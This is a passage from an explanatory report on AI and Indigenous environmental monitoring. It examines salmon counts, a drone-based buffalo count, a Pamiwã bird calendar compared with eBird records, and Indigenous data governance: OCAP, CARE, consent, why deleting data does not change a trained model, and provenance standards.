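Each Nation owns its raw video and shares it under an agreement with the project. Xu and colleagues write that these agreements allow researchers to use the labelled data for training and open research. A Nation can withdraw and have its data removed from public repositories, though none had done so by 2025. Removal would not affect copies that others had already downloaded or models already trained on the data.

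The Nations' control over the models is less clear. Simon Fraser University trained the models in the 2023 study on its own computers, and the team has promised to make its data and models open source. A Nation with the staff and equipment could then run a copy without the university. Open release also lets others use a model trained on data about the Nation's fish, which is one reason owning the data does not by itself determine who benefits.

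MIT Solve's *SalmonVision Collaborative*, the project's application to a programme for social ventures, describes a plan to charge agencies and companies for the web app and keep it free for First Nations. The Wild Salmon Center, the Pacific Salmon Foundation, the university and Aeria, a technology company, were discussing the future business structure and how to share revenue. The application does not include any First Nation in those discussions, although it says that 32 First Nations managers and technical staff were collaborating on the project.

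### Whether a count changes a Nation's standing with DFO

Atlas told The Narwhal that good in-season data "should put the nations in the driver's seat", because they would know more about their salmon than DFO does. According to the project's application, government managers often use a lack of data as an excuse to keep existing rules. An independent count would make that excuse harder to defend. Some First Nations already help set commercial and recreational harvests under agreements with the government, and an independent count could strengthen their arguments when they do.

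Research with other Nations supports part of this case. For *Knowledge Co-Production & Centering Indigenous Voices in Pacific Salmon Monitoring & Management*, Steel (2025) worked with 31 Nations and Tribes from Alaska to Oregon. Interviews showed that they monitor salmon both to exercise their sovereignty and to produce data independent of governments. Atlas was on Steel's dissertation committee, so this study is not fully independent support for the project's view.

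Steel also worked with 51 First Nations to assess Canada's 1999 Salmon Allocation Policy, which commits the government to conserving salmon and giving First Nations priority access to them. The assessment found that DFO had systematically failed to meet both commitments since the policy began. If DFO does not follow its own policy, more accurate counts may not change its decisions. Thompson and colleagues raised a similar concern in their review of Indigenous monitoring.

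A count could be used against the Nation that made it. If few salmon reach the weir, DFO might press the Nation to stop fishing in the river while boats continue to catch the same population at sea. The Nation would need a say over the marine fishery as well as its own. One way to get it is through the Pacific Salmon Commission, through which Canada and the United States manage shared salmon. Four First Nations on the central coast nominated Atlas to represent them on one of its panels, and a biologist from the Haida Fisheries Program sits on a technical committee.

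Independence from DFO also depends on money and on other kinds of data. The Nations own the counts but still rely partly on government grants to produce them, since a joint federal-provincial fund has supported SalmonVision. Elsewhere on the coast, five Nuu-chah-nulth Nations are investing in their own genetic testing of salmon. *First Nations Invest in Genomics Testing for their Fisheries* (Gamage, 2026) reports that these Nations will soon no longer need DFO to process data they use for management.

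Saved video gives a Nation an advantage in a dispute, because both sides can recount the same fish. They could agree in advance on which hours of video to check, who will check them and how much error to accept. DFO would then have less reason to dismiss an unwelcome result. The Heiltsuk harvest shows that a Nation can use its count to manage its own fishery. The published accounts of SalmonVision do not describe DFO closing or reducing a marine fishery because of a low weir count.

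## A Cape buffalo count and Indigenous ecological calendars in Amazonia

A First Nation can check SalmonVision by having people recount the same video. Two papers published in *Ecology and Evolution* in 2026 compared numerical data with local people's knowledge of animals, which is harder to check by recounting. In Botswana, a machine-assisted count of a buffalo herd came close to estimates from people who work nearby. In the Colombian Amazon, birdwatchers' records partly matched an Indigenous calendar. Both matches are weaker evidence than they appear because some of the same people contributed to both sides of the comparison.

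### Who knew about the buffalo

Every dry season, Cape buffalo gather in the marshy south of the Mababe Depression, part of an ancient lake bed in northern Botswana. Most mixed herds have fewer than 1,000 animals. In September 2022, a Silverback Productions crew working for Netflix filmed a much larger herd and asked buffalo specialists to help estimate its size. *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Local Ecological Knowledge* (Bennitt, Costelloe and colleagues, 2026) describes the count and the interviews that followed.

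The scientists therefore learned of the herd from the filmmakers. The researchers interviewed a concession manager, two filmmakers and a professional guide from the Mababe community, and about 25 residents came to a meeting in Mababe village. The paper lists "indigenous knowledge" as a keyword, but it doesn't name an Indigenous people or identify any informant as Indigenous. Most of what it calls local ecological knowledge came from people in the wildlife industry.

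The residents knew little about the great herd. They said they couldn't count buffalo because the animals were usually in thick vegetation, and they mostly talked about the precautions they took when buffalo came near the village. The community's lead escort guide had heard of the herd in 2019 but had never seen it. Bennitt and colleagues suggest that residents mainly experience buffalo as a danger, while others profit from tourism and filming. The buffalo may also keep away from the settlement.

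The industry informants described changes in the herd that a 23-minute film could not show. They said the herd was there from August to October and left in the rainy season, perhaps because wet soil is hard for large animals to walk on. Smaller herds joined and left it, and lion hunts sometimes split it up. One informant reported 18 different male lions in 2022 and ten buffalo kills in 21 days. The informants disagreed about whether the buffalo spend the rainy season in the nearby woodland or travel further, so the researchers recommend studying their movements.

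### Counting the herd from a film

The drone hovered about 100 metres up and filmed at an angle while the herd walked away beneath it. This suited a documentary, but it meant that buffalo often hid one another. The count took five steps:

1. The researchers drew boxes around buffalo in 458 small pieces of the video, to train and test an object detector.
2. The detector searched every third frame, and tracking software joined its detections into 4,868 paths.
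3. The researchers drew a line across the picture and kept only the 2,972 paths that crossed it completely. This removed broken paths, which could have counted one animal several times.
4. Three researchers separately watched 95 short clips and counted the buffalo that crossed the line without a tracking dot. They disagreed on 34 clips, so one of them reviewed those again and identified each missed animal.
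5. A fourth researcher repeated eight of the 34 clips to measure that reviewer's errors.

The reviewers found 30 missed buffalo in the clips they agreed on and 681 in the others:

Count = 2,972 + 30 + (681 × 0.99 / 1.00) = 3,676

The 0.99 corrects for buffalo that the reviewer counted twice, and the 1.00 is the estimated share of missed animals that she found. The software supplied about 81% of the total, and people had to find the rest. All the reviewers were authors of the paper, and none of the local informants took part in the check.

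The video ended while buffalo were still arriving. To estimate how many came afterwards, the researchers fitted a curve to the number crossing the line over time, assuming that this number rose to a single peak and then gradually fell. The curve predicted about 445 more animals, with a plausible range from none to 1,298. The published estimate for the whole herd is 4,128, with a range of 3,676 to 5,041.

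Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the missing end of the film, since errors by the reviewer would add only about 67 animals. Bennitt and colleagues warn that a second wave of buffalo could have followed, which would put the total nearer the top of the range. A few more minutes of filming would probably have improved the estimate more than a better detector would have.

The informants had estimated the herd at 3,000 to 4,000 buffalo. Bennitt and colleagues conclude from the close match that the informants' understanding of the herd's ecology is probably reliable too. That goes further than the evidence, because someone can estimate a herd's size correctly without knowing why it gathers.

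The estimates may not have been independent of the film either. The filmmaker responsible for the footage was one of the first two informants, who then directed the researchers to others. The paper dates the conversations it cites to 2023, after the filming. Some informants may also have known that a 2018 aerial survey had estimated 3,498 buffalo in the depression. Estimates written down before anyone saw the film would have been a better test.

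### What the Pamiwã calendar records

*Applying Two-Eyed Seeing to Pair Indigenous Ecological Calendars and Community Science Data* (Acevedo-Charry, Rivera-Velasco and colleagues, 2026) compares a calendar of the Pamiwã people, also known as Cubeo, with records from birdwatchers visiting the area around Mitú, a town in the Colombian Amazon. The researchers used the Mi'kmaw principle of Two-Eyed Seeing to guide how they paired the two kinds of knowledge. The paper reports no use of AI.

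The calendar came out of a bird programme at SENA, Colombia's public training institute. Gloria Rivera-Velasco, a Nasa woman who leads the programme, worried that young Indigenous people were losing touch with their Elders' knowledge. *Calendario ecológico sobre las aves desde la cosmovisión Pamiwã (Cubeo)* (Rivera-Velasco, González and colleagues, 2026) describes how students from nearby Indigenous communities walked the trails and listed the birds they identified with a scientific field guide. The students then talked with Elders about how those birds figure in stories, food, rituals and the movement of the stars.

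The resulting calendar places 258 kinds of bird in the months when people associate them with the territory. The Pamiwã year starts with *Arú*, a cold spell around the middle of the Western year, and then has three seasons:

| Season | Approximate months | Some of what happens |
|---|---|---|
| *Pamurɨmɨ* | Mid-August to November | The rains ease, and many trees flower and fruit |
| *Ɨhɨrɨmɨ* | December to mid-March | The river falls, and families burn and plant their plots |
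| *Okorɨmɨ* | Mid-March to mid-August | The rains return, fish spawn and the river floods the forest |

Such calendars can cover more than wildlife. *Indigenous ecological calendars and seasonal vector-borne diseases in the Colombian Amazon* (Jiménez, Cárdenas Carrillo and colleagues, 2023) examines seven calendars from the region and reports that, according to Indigenous knowledge, the risk of illness is greater during the two periods when water levels change.

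Rivera-Velasco and colleagues write that a mention of a bird in the calendar shows the community's connection with it, especially when the seasons are changing. A month without a mention does not mean that the bird was absent. A bird could live near a village all year and appear in the calendar only when people take its song as a signal to do something.

### Pairing the calendar with birdwatchers' lists

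The other source was eBird, an online platform where volunteers submit lists of the birds they have seen or heard. Around Mitú, most of these volunteers are tourists. Acevedo-Charry and colleagues removed incomplete lists and those that covered too much time or distance, which left about 37% of almost 140,000 records, from 2011 to 2025.

The remaining eBird data contained 587 species, including all but five of the calendar's 258. Both sources listed the most species in the dry season, but birdwatchers also searched the most then, and more searching usually finds more species.

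The sources differed more on which months each bird was present. For example, the calendar mentions the green-backed trogon mostly in the wet season, but birdwatchers recorded it all year. Acevedo-Charry and colleagues suggest that people may interact with the bird differently from season to season, even if it never leaves.

To compare abundance, Rivera-Velasco and her colleague Walter Gabriel Estrada led the choice of eight culturally important species. The researchers then worked out each one's share of the birds on every list. If a list had 60 birds and three were magpie tanagers, for instance, the share would be 3/60, or 5%. These are six of the eight:

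| Bird | What it signals | Peaks in the calendar | Peaks in eBird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie tanager | Ripe peach palm fruit | September, October, March | October and March in some years |
| Silver-beaked tanager | Ripe peach palm fruit | August, October, December, March | October to April, highest in December |
| White-fronted nunbird | Start of the dry season | December, February, April | November, January, March, May |
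| Greater ani | Start of the wet season | March | May |
| Fork-tailed flycatcher | Migration | October, March, June | March |
| Wood stork | Migration | November, March | No usable records |

### An agreement over ripe fruit

The magpie tanager, or *pinikabo*, is one of the better matches between the calendar and birdwatchers' lists. When it pecks at the fruit of the peach palm, the Pamiwã know that the fruit is ready to harvest. The palms fruit in September and October and again in February and March. The calendar marks the bird as more abundant in September, October and March, and the share of birdwatchers' lists that included it rose in October and March.

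If the two eBird peaks had fallen in random months, both would have landed in the calendar's three marked months only about once in 22 tries. But the peaks appeared only in some years, and the researchers compared several species, so one or two good matches are less surprising than that figure suggests. The match supports the calendar's timing but not the link with ripe fruit, because the birdwatchers' counts don't show what the tanagers were eating. The evidence for that link is still the Pamiwã's own observation.

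A looser comparison can easily produce a match, as with the blue-grey tanager. The calendar marks it in March, July, August, October and December. If a peak one month early or late still counts as a match, only a peak in May would fail.

### A disagreement over the start of the dry season

The fast song of the white-fronted nunbird, or *piabecó*, sounds like laughter to the Pamiwã. In their tradition, when the bird laughs in the forest, the dry season is coming and it is time to burn and plant the plots. The calendar marks the bird in December, February and April, none of which matches the eBird peaks in November, January, March and May.

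Acevedo-Charry and colleagues describe the sources as similar but about a month apart. They suggest that shifts of this size in some species may partly reflect a changing climate. Elders have noticed that the birds whose calls announce the seasons now call at different times. Since the calendar draws on knowledge passed down over generations, it could preserve an older timing. But the usable eBird records begin only in 2011, so they can't show when the nunbird peaked before then.

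A simpler explanation is that the Pamiwã listen for a change in the song, while birdwatchers report how many birds they found. The same number of nunbirds could sing much more in December. In an earlier comparison, Rivera-Velasco and colleagues could not confirm from eBird that the nunbird called more at the start of the dry season. Sound recordings from October to February over several years would be a fairer test.

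The co-authors also offer two explanations for the general differences. The Indigenous co-authors point out that birdwatchers stay near Mitú, the road, trails and rivers, while the Pamiwã know far more of the territory. The Western co-authors think a bird's mention in the calendar reflects how noticeable and important it is more than whether it is present. Both explanations could be right. The wood stork, for example, is central to a Pamiwã story about migration but does not appear in the filtered eBird lists.

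Before comparing the sources, the researchers reasoned that pairing them would be most useful if they had important similarities and "modest differences". They did not define modest, so it is hard to tell what result would have counted against this idea. They want both kinds of knowledge to inform decisions about the territory, and they reject the view that agreement with eBird validates Indigenous knowledge.

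### Whether agreement is independent confirmation

Agreement between two sources is stronger evidence when a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in the other. The two closest estimates for the Karuk elk came from the same type of model, and some of the same people contributed to both the calendar and eBird at Mitú.

An earlier version of the study, *Adaptive strategies for biodiversity monitoring integrating Indigenous ecological calendars* (Acevedo-Charry, Rivera-Velasco and colleagues, 2026), names four contributors to the calendar who also guide birdwatchers. A guide who has learned from Elders that a bird calls in a certain place in March can take visitors there that month, and the visitors will report the bird to eBird. The resulting match between the calendar and the eBird records would partly reflect how well the guide had learned from the Elders.

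The researchers also overlap. Orlando Acevedo-Charry, who led the comparison, co-wrote the calendar paper and has submitted an eBird list jointly with the SENA bird group. He and Fernando Cediel, another co-author, are volunteer eBird reviewers for Colombia. The calendar already combines Indigenous and Western knowledge, because the students used a scientific field guide.

The calendar and the eBird records could both still be accurate, and tourists also submitted lists without these guides. The paper does not report how many lists the guides influenced. The researchers could repeat the comparison without lists from trips that calendar contributors guided. Because local guides may not have eBird accounts, someone would have to ask them which trips they led. The overlap between guides and calendar contributors is also a poor explanation for disagreements between the two sources. If a guide's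 knowledge shaped both sources and they still differ over the nunbird, the difference deserves more attention.

The study also compared local observations with climate data. People around Mitú reported more heat while working their plots and less predictable rain. Satellite-based data show higher temperatures in 1995 to 2026 than in 1980 to 1995, especially the daily minimum, and more variable rainfall. Nobody in Mitú helped produce those data, so the agreement is stronger evidence than a match with eBird, but it does not show that the birds have changed their timing.

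### Authorship, consent and the return of results

The buffalo paper's six authors are all researchers. The informants agreed to be interviewed, and where relevant they signed forms allowing the paper to cite them. The paper credits three of them by surname for particular statements, which is reasonable for an interview, but it doesn't record them taking any part in interpreting the results. It mentions the residents at the village meeting only as a group. It doesn't describe anyone reporting the count back to Mababe, where most people would not have known it.

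The knowledge holders had a much larger role at Mitú. Eight of the 17 authors are Indigenous, including the Pamiwã Elder Luis Enrique Llanos Rodríguez, whom the paper credits with supervision and validation as well as data work. Acevedo-Charry translated every draft and the replies to peer reviewers into Spanish. Rivera-Velasco and Estrada shared the translations with the team in Mitú and relayed the team's comments.

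The text changed in ways that fit the Indigenous co-authors' concerns. The first version, from March 2026, invited local people to value their ancestral knowledge and link it with standardised monitoring tools. The published paper says it does not aim to replace Indigenous knowledge with such tools, and that one of its goals is to challenge the stereotype that this knowledge is worth less than science. Peer reviewers may also have prompted some of these changes.

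Even so, not everyone who contributed became an author. The first version thanks more than 20 former members and collaborators of the bird group, and reports that two people invited to be authors did not reply. Some who were authors also go uncredited in the online record for Acevedo-Charry and colleagues' preprint, which names only eight authors and omits six of the eight Indigenous ones, including Llanos Rodríguez.

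The published paper says that community representatives evaluated and validated the study, but its main text does not describe how the Elders consented to the use of their knowledge. Logistics prevented the team from holding a participatory Indigenous peer review. Researchers working with the Cacua people, also in Vaupés, had used one for a paper describing a new palm species. The Mitú team did revise eBird's list of shared birdwatching sites to suit local interests, which should make visitors' future records more useful to the people who live there.

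## Who controls the data and the trained models

At Mitú, the Elders' knowledge went into a calendar and then into a published paper, which anyone can now copy. A people that holds its own records can refuse to share them, but once somebody has trained a model on a copy, deleting the records does not undo the training. Treaties oblige some governments to consult Indigenous peoples, but most rules written specifically for Indigenous data are voluntary. Control therefore depends heavily on what Indigenous peoples and project teams agree on before data collection begins.

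### Consent in practice and in law

Free, prior and informed consent has to cover several decisions. A council might let a team put up cameras and count the animals, but refuse to let anyone train a model on the photographs, publish that model or sell it. The team therefore has to ask the people's own institutions to approve each use, and tell them who will hold the data. Satellite monitoring is harder to refuse, because operators photograph the ground without asking the people who live there. A people can usually withhold only its own maps, place names and field checks.

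Whether a government must seek consent depends on the law that applies.

| Instrument | Legal status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples | Not a treaty; has force where national law or courts apply it | Consent before states approve projects affecting Indigenous lands |
| Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization | Treaty, binding on states that ratify it | Consultation that aims at agreement or consent |
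| Convention on Biological Diversity | Treaty, binding on its parties | Respect for traditional knowledge, subject to national law |
| 2024 treaty of the World Intellectual Property Organization | Treaty, binding only on states that join | Disclosure of the source when a patent draws on genetic resources or related traditional knowledge |

Peru and Colombia have ratified Convention 169, but Australia, Canada and the United States have not. None of the four sets rules for training a model on monitoring data.

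National law often leaves the same gap. *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), a draft study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, found that many states had yet to write free, prior and informed consent into their legislation. Chile, for example, had no specific law on collective rights over Indigenous data. The study advises states to pass such laws, but its advice is not binding. The Expert Mechanism advises the UN Human Rights Council, where a 2025 draft resolution only took note of the study.

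Privacy law mostly protects individuals. In Dialogue Earth's *AI governance must respect Indigenous peoples*, Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, a Mbororo environmental activist from Chad, says that such laws do not adequately protect a community's rights over its traditional knowledge or territorial information. A hunter might be able to demand the deletion of a photograph that shows her face, but privacy law may give her people no claim over the location of a caribou calving ground, because it identifies no one.

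### What OCAP and CARE require

First Nations in Canada developed the principles of ownership, control, access and possession (OCAP) in 1998 in response to research that had not respected their rights or interests, according to the First Nations Information Governance Centre (2022). The committee that wrote them started with the first three and soon added possession. The centre has looked after the principles since 2010.

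The principles were written long before today's image models, but they can be applied to them. For a First Nation's camera-trap project, they might mean the following:

| Principle | Photographs | Model trained on the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The First Nation owns them collectively | The agreement says who owns the model |
| Control | The First Nation decides what to photograph and who may use the results | It decides whether anyone may train a model, and for what purpose |
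| Access | It can see its photographs wherever somebody stores them | It can run the model and see the test results |
| Possession | It keeps them on equipment it controls | It keeps a working copy |

The First Nations Information Governance Centre (2014) describes OCAP as an expression of First Nations' jurisdiction and quotes Bonnie Healy, who said, "We cannot pick and choose which elements" to follow. The SalmonVision agreements meet OCAP only in part, because the Nations own the video but have less clear control over the models.

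*About FNIGC*, a page on the First Nations Information Governance Centre's own website, calls OCAP the "de facto standard" for research with First Nations. Researchers are therefore strongly expected to follow it, but it is not a Canadian statute. A First Nation can give the principles legal force through its own laws or a contract.

The CARE principles are for Indigenous data anywhere in the world. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance (GIDA), an international network, released them in September 2019. A monitoring project could apply them like this:

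- **Collective benefit:** the people gain from the project, for instance by getting results in time to plan a burn.
- **Authority to control:** their own institutions govern the data.
- **Responsibility:** anyone using the data can show how that use supports the people.
- **Ethics:** the team weighs benefits and harms from the people's point of view, including harms from later uses.

Unlike OCAP, CARE does not require a people to possess its own data. A university could keep a people's recordings on its own server and still follow CARE if the people governed their use. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples treats CARE as a baseline for places where a people has no data rules of its own. It wants states and companies to follow a people's own rules where they exist, and it wants Indigenous sovereignty to extend to AI models as well as data.

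Even where good rules exist, governments may not use them. In New Zealand, Māori experts designed a data governance model for the whole public service. Te Kāhui Raraunga, the Māori organisation behind the model, told the Expert Mechanism that government agencies had made only limited use of it and that outsiders still controlled much Māori data.

### Where CARE conflicts with open data

Publishing data lets others check the results, combine the data with surveys from elsewhere and avoid paying for the same work twice. The FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, serve these aims. FAIR data need not be open to everyone, because "accessible" can mean that users must apply for permission. But many funders and journals expect open release unless a team can justify an exception.

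The conflict with CARE is sharpest over reuse. A common open licence, CC BY, lets anyone use the data for any purpose, even commercial, if they credit the source. The publisher cannot later withdraw that permission from anyone who follows the terms. So a people might release a map to help plan a park and have no say when a company uses it to look for minerals. Bixcul and Chakma report in *Indigenous Peoples and the Mineral Footprint of Artificial Intelligence* that exploration companies already train AI on old maps, reports and handwritten notes. Conservation data can also become a product. The Expert Mechanism describes private projects that record images and sound from Indigenous territories, convert the information into digital tokens and trade them as financial products.

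Gonzalez and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two in their Biodiversity Monitoring Standards Framework. It would require free, prior and informed consent and ask teams to disclose, before collecting data, how they intend to use it and any secondary uses they expect. Indigenous partners would help design levels of access, so some data could be public, some available only under agreement and some closed to outsiders.

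In the worked example, a national agency uses machine learning and satellite images to map forests at a resolution of 10 metres. At the request of Indigenous partners, it shows sacred groves in less detail in the public version. If only the groves are blurred, the blurring could reveal where they are. The satellite images are free, so if the agency also released its trained model, anyone could run it on them and restore the detail. Showing a grove at full resolution but labelling it only as forest might reveal less. If people could recognise the grove by its shape, the agency would have to blur a much wider area and accept a less useful map.

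Two of the framework's provisions could also weaken consent in practice. It makes national ownership of monitoring data a founding principle while recognising Indigenous data ownership, so a government and a people could both claim the same record. To certify the design of the forest map, the agency would show evidence of consultation, such as approval from stakeholders and rightsholders. That evidence would be more convincing if it included proof that the communities could have stopped the map. The framework is still a proposal and binds nobody unless a government, funder or company adopts it.

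### How Mapeo and SIKU protect records

Software can enforce some of these choices. Mapeo and SIKU, two tools made for Indigenous communities, do so in nearly opposite ways.

Digital Democracy, a non-profit now called Awana Digital, developed Mapeo with Indigenous partners including the Waorani in Ecuador. A monitor takes a photograph or marks a place on a phone, and the record is stored on that phone. When monitors meet, their devices can exchange records directly over a local network, without the internet or a central server. This suits forest patrols, and it means no company holds a central database that a government could demand or a hacker could steal.

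Direct exchange also puts copies of the records on several devices. If police or loggers seize one phone, they may get far more than its owner recorded. The software cannot stop a member from exporting the data and emailing it to a partner.

In 2019 the Arctic Eider Society, a charity based in Sanikiluaq, Nunavut, launched SIKU, named after the Inuktitut word for sea ice. Hunters use its app and website to post ice conditions, wildlife sightings and harvests alongside satellite images and weather information. Users keep ownership of their posts and choose who can see them. Because SIKU is an online service, a warning about thin ice can reach other travellers quickly, but users have to trust whoever runs it.

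| | Mapeo | SIKU |
|---|---|---|
| Where shared records are | On the group's own devices | On a central online service |
| Main protection | No outside company needs to hold the data | Users choose the audience for each post |
| Main weakness | One lost or seized phone can expose the group's records | A security failure at the service could expose many users' records |
| Withdrawing a record | The group has to delete it from every device | The service can delete its own copy |

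Neither design can retrieve a copy that someone has saved elsewhere. The better design depends on the record. Reports of dangerous ice should probably be public, while the location of a burial ground should stay on the community's own devices, if anyone records it at all.

Awana Digital released Mapeo's successor, CoMapeo, in 2024. Like Mapeo, it lets devices exchange records directly, and it organises records into projects that people join by invitation. A group can also run its own server to exchange records over the internet, which gives it a backup but also requires it to protect the server. A community choosing either CoMapeo or SIKU in 2026 should test how the current version exports and deletes records, and check whether its terms allow anyone to train models on those records.

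### A sensitive record on its way to a model

Suppose a hunter photographs a moose at a mineral lick, where animals come to eat salty soil, and the lick is beside an old burial ground. Her phone saves the time and coordinates, often in the image file itself. She could turn location off, record only the name of the valley, or take no photograph. An opinion piece published by the United Nations (2026) argues that some knowledge should not be digitised at all. Keeping the burial ground's location out of digital records may be the only reliable way to protect it.

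If a land steward shares a photograph of a moose at a burial ground, copies may end up on a project laptop, a partner's server and several backups. Someone then draws a box around the moose and labels it. The label "moose" reveals little, but a label such as "moose at burial ground" would let people use an ordinary wildlife photograph to find the site. The community could instead use a code for the site and keep the key to itself.

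Whether a model needs location data depends on its task. An object detector learns what a moose looks like, so the team can remove the coordinates before training, although a recognisable hill in the background might still reveal the location. A habitat model, which predicts where moose are likely to be, must be trained on locations. If it works well, it may predict a hotspot around the lick even though nobody published the hunter's coordinates.

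### Why deletion does not change the model

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, to reduce its errors on the training data. The finished model runs on those weights and no longer needs the records. A very simple invented model shows the problem. It has one weight, the average position of moose sightings along a river. Three sightings are at kilometres 10, 12 and 14, and the secret lick is at kilometre 40:

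Weight = (10 + 12 + 14 + 40) / 4 = 19

If the team deletes the record at kilometre 40 from its files, the weight is still 19. To remove the record's influence, the team has to calculate the average again from the other three:

New weight = (10 + 12 + 14) / 3 = 12

The old weight can also expose the deleted record. Anyone who knows the other three sightings can work it out:

(4 × 19) − (10 + 12 + 14) = 40

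A real image model has millions of weights, each shaped by thousands of records, so recovering a location is usually harder than this. But attackers can sometimes tell whether a particular record was in the training data, or reconstruct part of it. Unusual records are often the most exposed, and records of sacred sites and rare animals tend to be unusual.

The surest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the record and stop using the old version. Retraining a small wildlife detector may take hours or days on a suitable computer, but retraining a large general-purpose model could cost millions of dollars, so a company is unlikely to do it for one photograph. The team would also have to find any other models built from the old one, along with maps and labels the old one produced.

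Developers can reduce the computing needed to remove a record if they plan ahead, for example by dividing the training data into ten groups, training a separate model on each and averaging the ten predictions. Removing one record would then mean retraining one model on a tenth of the data. But each model would be trained on fewer examples, which could make it worse at recognising rare species. Other methods, known as machine unlearning, try to adjust the existing weights so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the record. They can be much faster than retraining, but it is hard to prove that the record no longer influences the model.

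Local training avoids much of this trouble. A First Nation could adapt a general detector on its own computer, keep both the photographs and the adapted model, and retrain whenever it liked. Gonzalez and colleagues also suggest federated learning, in which several groups train a shared model without pooling their raw data. Each group trains on its own computers and sends only the changes in the weights, but those changes can still reveal information about its data. In the river example, a group that shared the average of its sightings would reveal little about any one of them if it had a hundred, but would reveal the exact location if it had only one.

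Most projects will need a contract as well. Dosemagen, in *When participation becomes raw material*, argues that consent should continue after people hand over their data and that they should be able to withhold it or change its terms. For the hunter's photograph, a contract could make that possible with terms such as these:

1. The partner may train one named detector, but not a habitat model or a commercial product.
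2. It keeps a list of the records used in each version.
3. If the First Nation withdraws a record, the partner leaves it out of the next version and stops using the old one by a fixed date.
4. The partner may not pass the photographs or the model to anyone else without asking again.
5. The First Nation receives a working copy of the model and may inspect the list.

The third term would cost developers little if they already retrain every year. Unlike CARE, a contract is binding, but only on those who sign it, and a small First Nation may struggle to pay for a lawsuit against a large company. Releasing the weights publicly would also defeat the agreement, because anyone could download and keep the old version. A people that wants to be able to withdraw should probably not agree to open release, even though it would let other communities use the model for free.

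### Recording where data came from

A people cannot ask for a record's removal without knowing that a developer has used it. A new technical standard is meant to make such use easier to trace. IEEE (2025), an international organisation of engineers, approved its Recommended Practice for Provenance of Indigenous Peoples' Data (2890-2025) on 10 September 2025, published it on 14 November and lists it as an active standard. Local Contexts announced in *First global standard on Indigenous Peoples' data* that anyone can download it for free.

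The practice explains how to describe where data come from, link them to a people and place, and embed this information digitally. It covers old collections and future data from Indigenous lands and waters, according to GIDA's *IEEE Provenance*. The hunter's photograph could carry the name of her First Nation and a contact for permission. A developer who found it years later would know whom to ask, and the First Nation would have a better claim to a share of any benefits.

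The practice is only recommended, so it is voluntary unless a law, funder or contract requires it. It also doesn't give the people named in a record a veto over the record's use. Websites often strip information from image files when people upload them, and a model's weights contain no list of the photographs the model was trained on. Developers would therefore need a separate register linking each version of a model to its training data. Gonzalez and colleagues similarly want monitoring teams to document the training data and design of their AI.

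Provenance can create a risk if it links a sensitive record too precisely to a place. To avoid this, the public entry for the hunter's photograph could name the First Nation but leave out the lick.

### The Permanent Forum study

Ibrahim, a former chair of the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, presented a study of AI at the forum's 2026 session. Mongabay (2026) reports that the study covers how AI can help protect Indigenous lands and how it can damage them. AI can help communities detect deforestation, fires and illegal mining. In Chad, Indigenous herders combine their own maps with satellite data and predictive tools to anticipate droughts and secure routes for their animals. But drones, satellites and mapping tools can also expose sacred sites if outsiders use them without consulting people first.

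In *Indigenous land defenders are being killed and AI is scraping their knowledge*, Cugley reports that the study warns of "digital extractivism", in which AI developers take medicinal knowledge, stories and cultural designs from the internet without consent. The study recommends CARE and cites OCAP as a strong model. It also praises Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation that built speech recognition for the Māori language while keeping the recordings under Māori control. The study shows that communities can keep control of AI, but neither news report gives measurements of how much the tools in Chad or elsewhere have helped.

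Ibrahim told Dialogue Earth that consent should apply to the whole AI supply chain, from mines and data centres to the use of a finished tool. That would go well beyond current law in many countries.

### Energy, water and minerals

According to the study, AI's demand for energy, water and critical minerals leads to land-grabbing, overuse of water and damage to land. The available figures mostly cover data centres in general, which also run email, video and other services. Bixcul and Chakma, who work for Indigenous rights organisations, cite the International Energy Agency's projection that data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. AI is the biggest cause of the increase.

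US data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate cited in Mongabay's *Indigenous advocates push for rights protections around AI data centers* (2026). Generating their electricity consumed another 800 billion, about twelve times as much. A community that asks only about a data centre's cooling water could therefore miss most of the total, although the power stations may draw their water elsewhere.

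Copper makes up about 83% of AI's mineral footprint, according to a 2026 study cited by Bixcul and Chakma. They also cite an analysis that found 54% of 5,097 mining projects for energy-transition minerals were on or near Indigenous lands. Those mines also supply electric cars, power grids and renewable energy, so the figure indicates where new demand may fall but doesn't measure how much mining AI has caused. AI also helps companies find new deposits. KoBold Metals, which uses AI for exploration, plans to produce about 300,000 tonnes of copper a year from a deposit in Zambia.

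Indigenous peoples have both opposed and joined data centre projects. The Anacé people in north-eastern Brazil filed a complaint in 2025 against a $10 billion TikTok data centre, saying that the authorities had violated their right to consultation. This right is legally binding because Brazil has ratified Convention 169, but by July 2026 the case had made no progress. Three tribes in the United States, including the Seminole Nation of Oklahoma, have used their own authority to pass moratoriums on data centres. In Alberta, Canada, the Woodland Cree First Nation holds 51% of a planned 650-megawatt data centre. Majority ownership should give the Nation more influence than consultation would, but it also gives it a financial reason to accept environmental harm.

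Wildlife monitoring probably accounts for very little of this demand. A laptop running MegaDetector on all of Warddeken's photographs would use about 27 to 45 kilowatt-hours, assuming it drew 60 watts for 19 to 31 days. A 100-megawatt data centre uses that much in under two seconds. A project that sends every image to a large general-purpose model would use more energy than one that processes images locally, and would also give up possession of its data.

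An AI model's small environmental footprint does not show that people living beside a mine or data centre consented to having it there. Ibrahim told Dialogue Earth that using AI to monitor forest loss "does not compensate" for AI growth that uses more energy, minerals and water or destroys habitat. A ranger group can choose a small model and run it on its own laptop, but it cannot control where technology companies build data centres.

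## The dispute over encoding Indigenous knowledge in AI

People disagree about whether an elder's words belong in an AI model at all, even when a contract settles who may train a model on them. Some researchers want to build Indigenous knowledge into AI, others want to redesign AI around it, and some Indigenous people reject both ideas. Scholars were already arguing in the 1990s about what happened when officials turned such knowledge into archives and maps. Their work suggests that a label good enough for one decision can be misleading for another, and that even a perfect label doesn't settle who should make the decision.

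In a hypothetical case, an elder visits 40 wetlands at the end of the dry season and judges 12 of them unhealthy. Weeds have covered the water at six of these, and the water tastes wrong at three. The plants and water seem fine at the other three, but families have stopped coming there to burn, hunt and teach their children, and the elder considers a wetland unhealthy if nobody looks after it.

A monitoring team with a drone could put his judgement into a model as:

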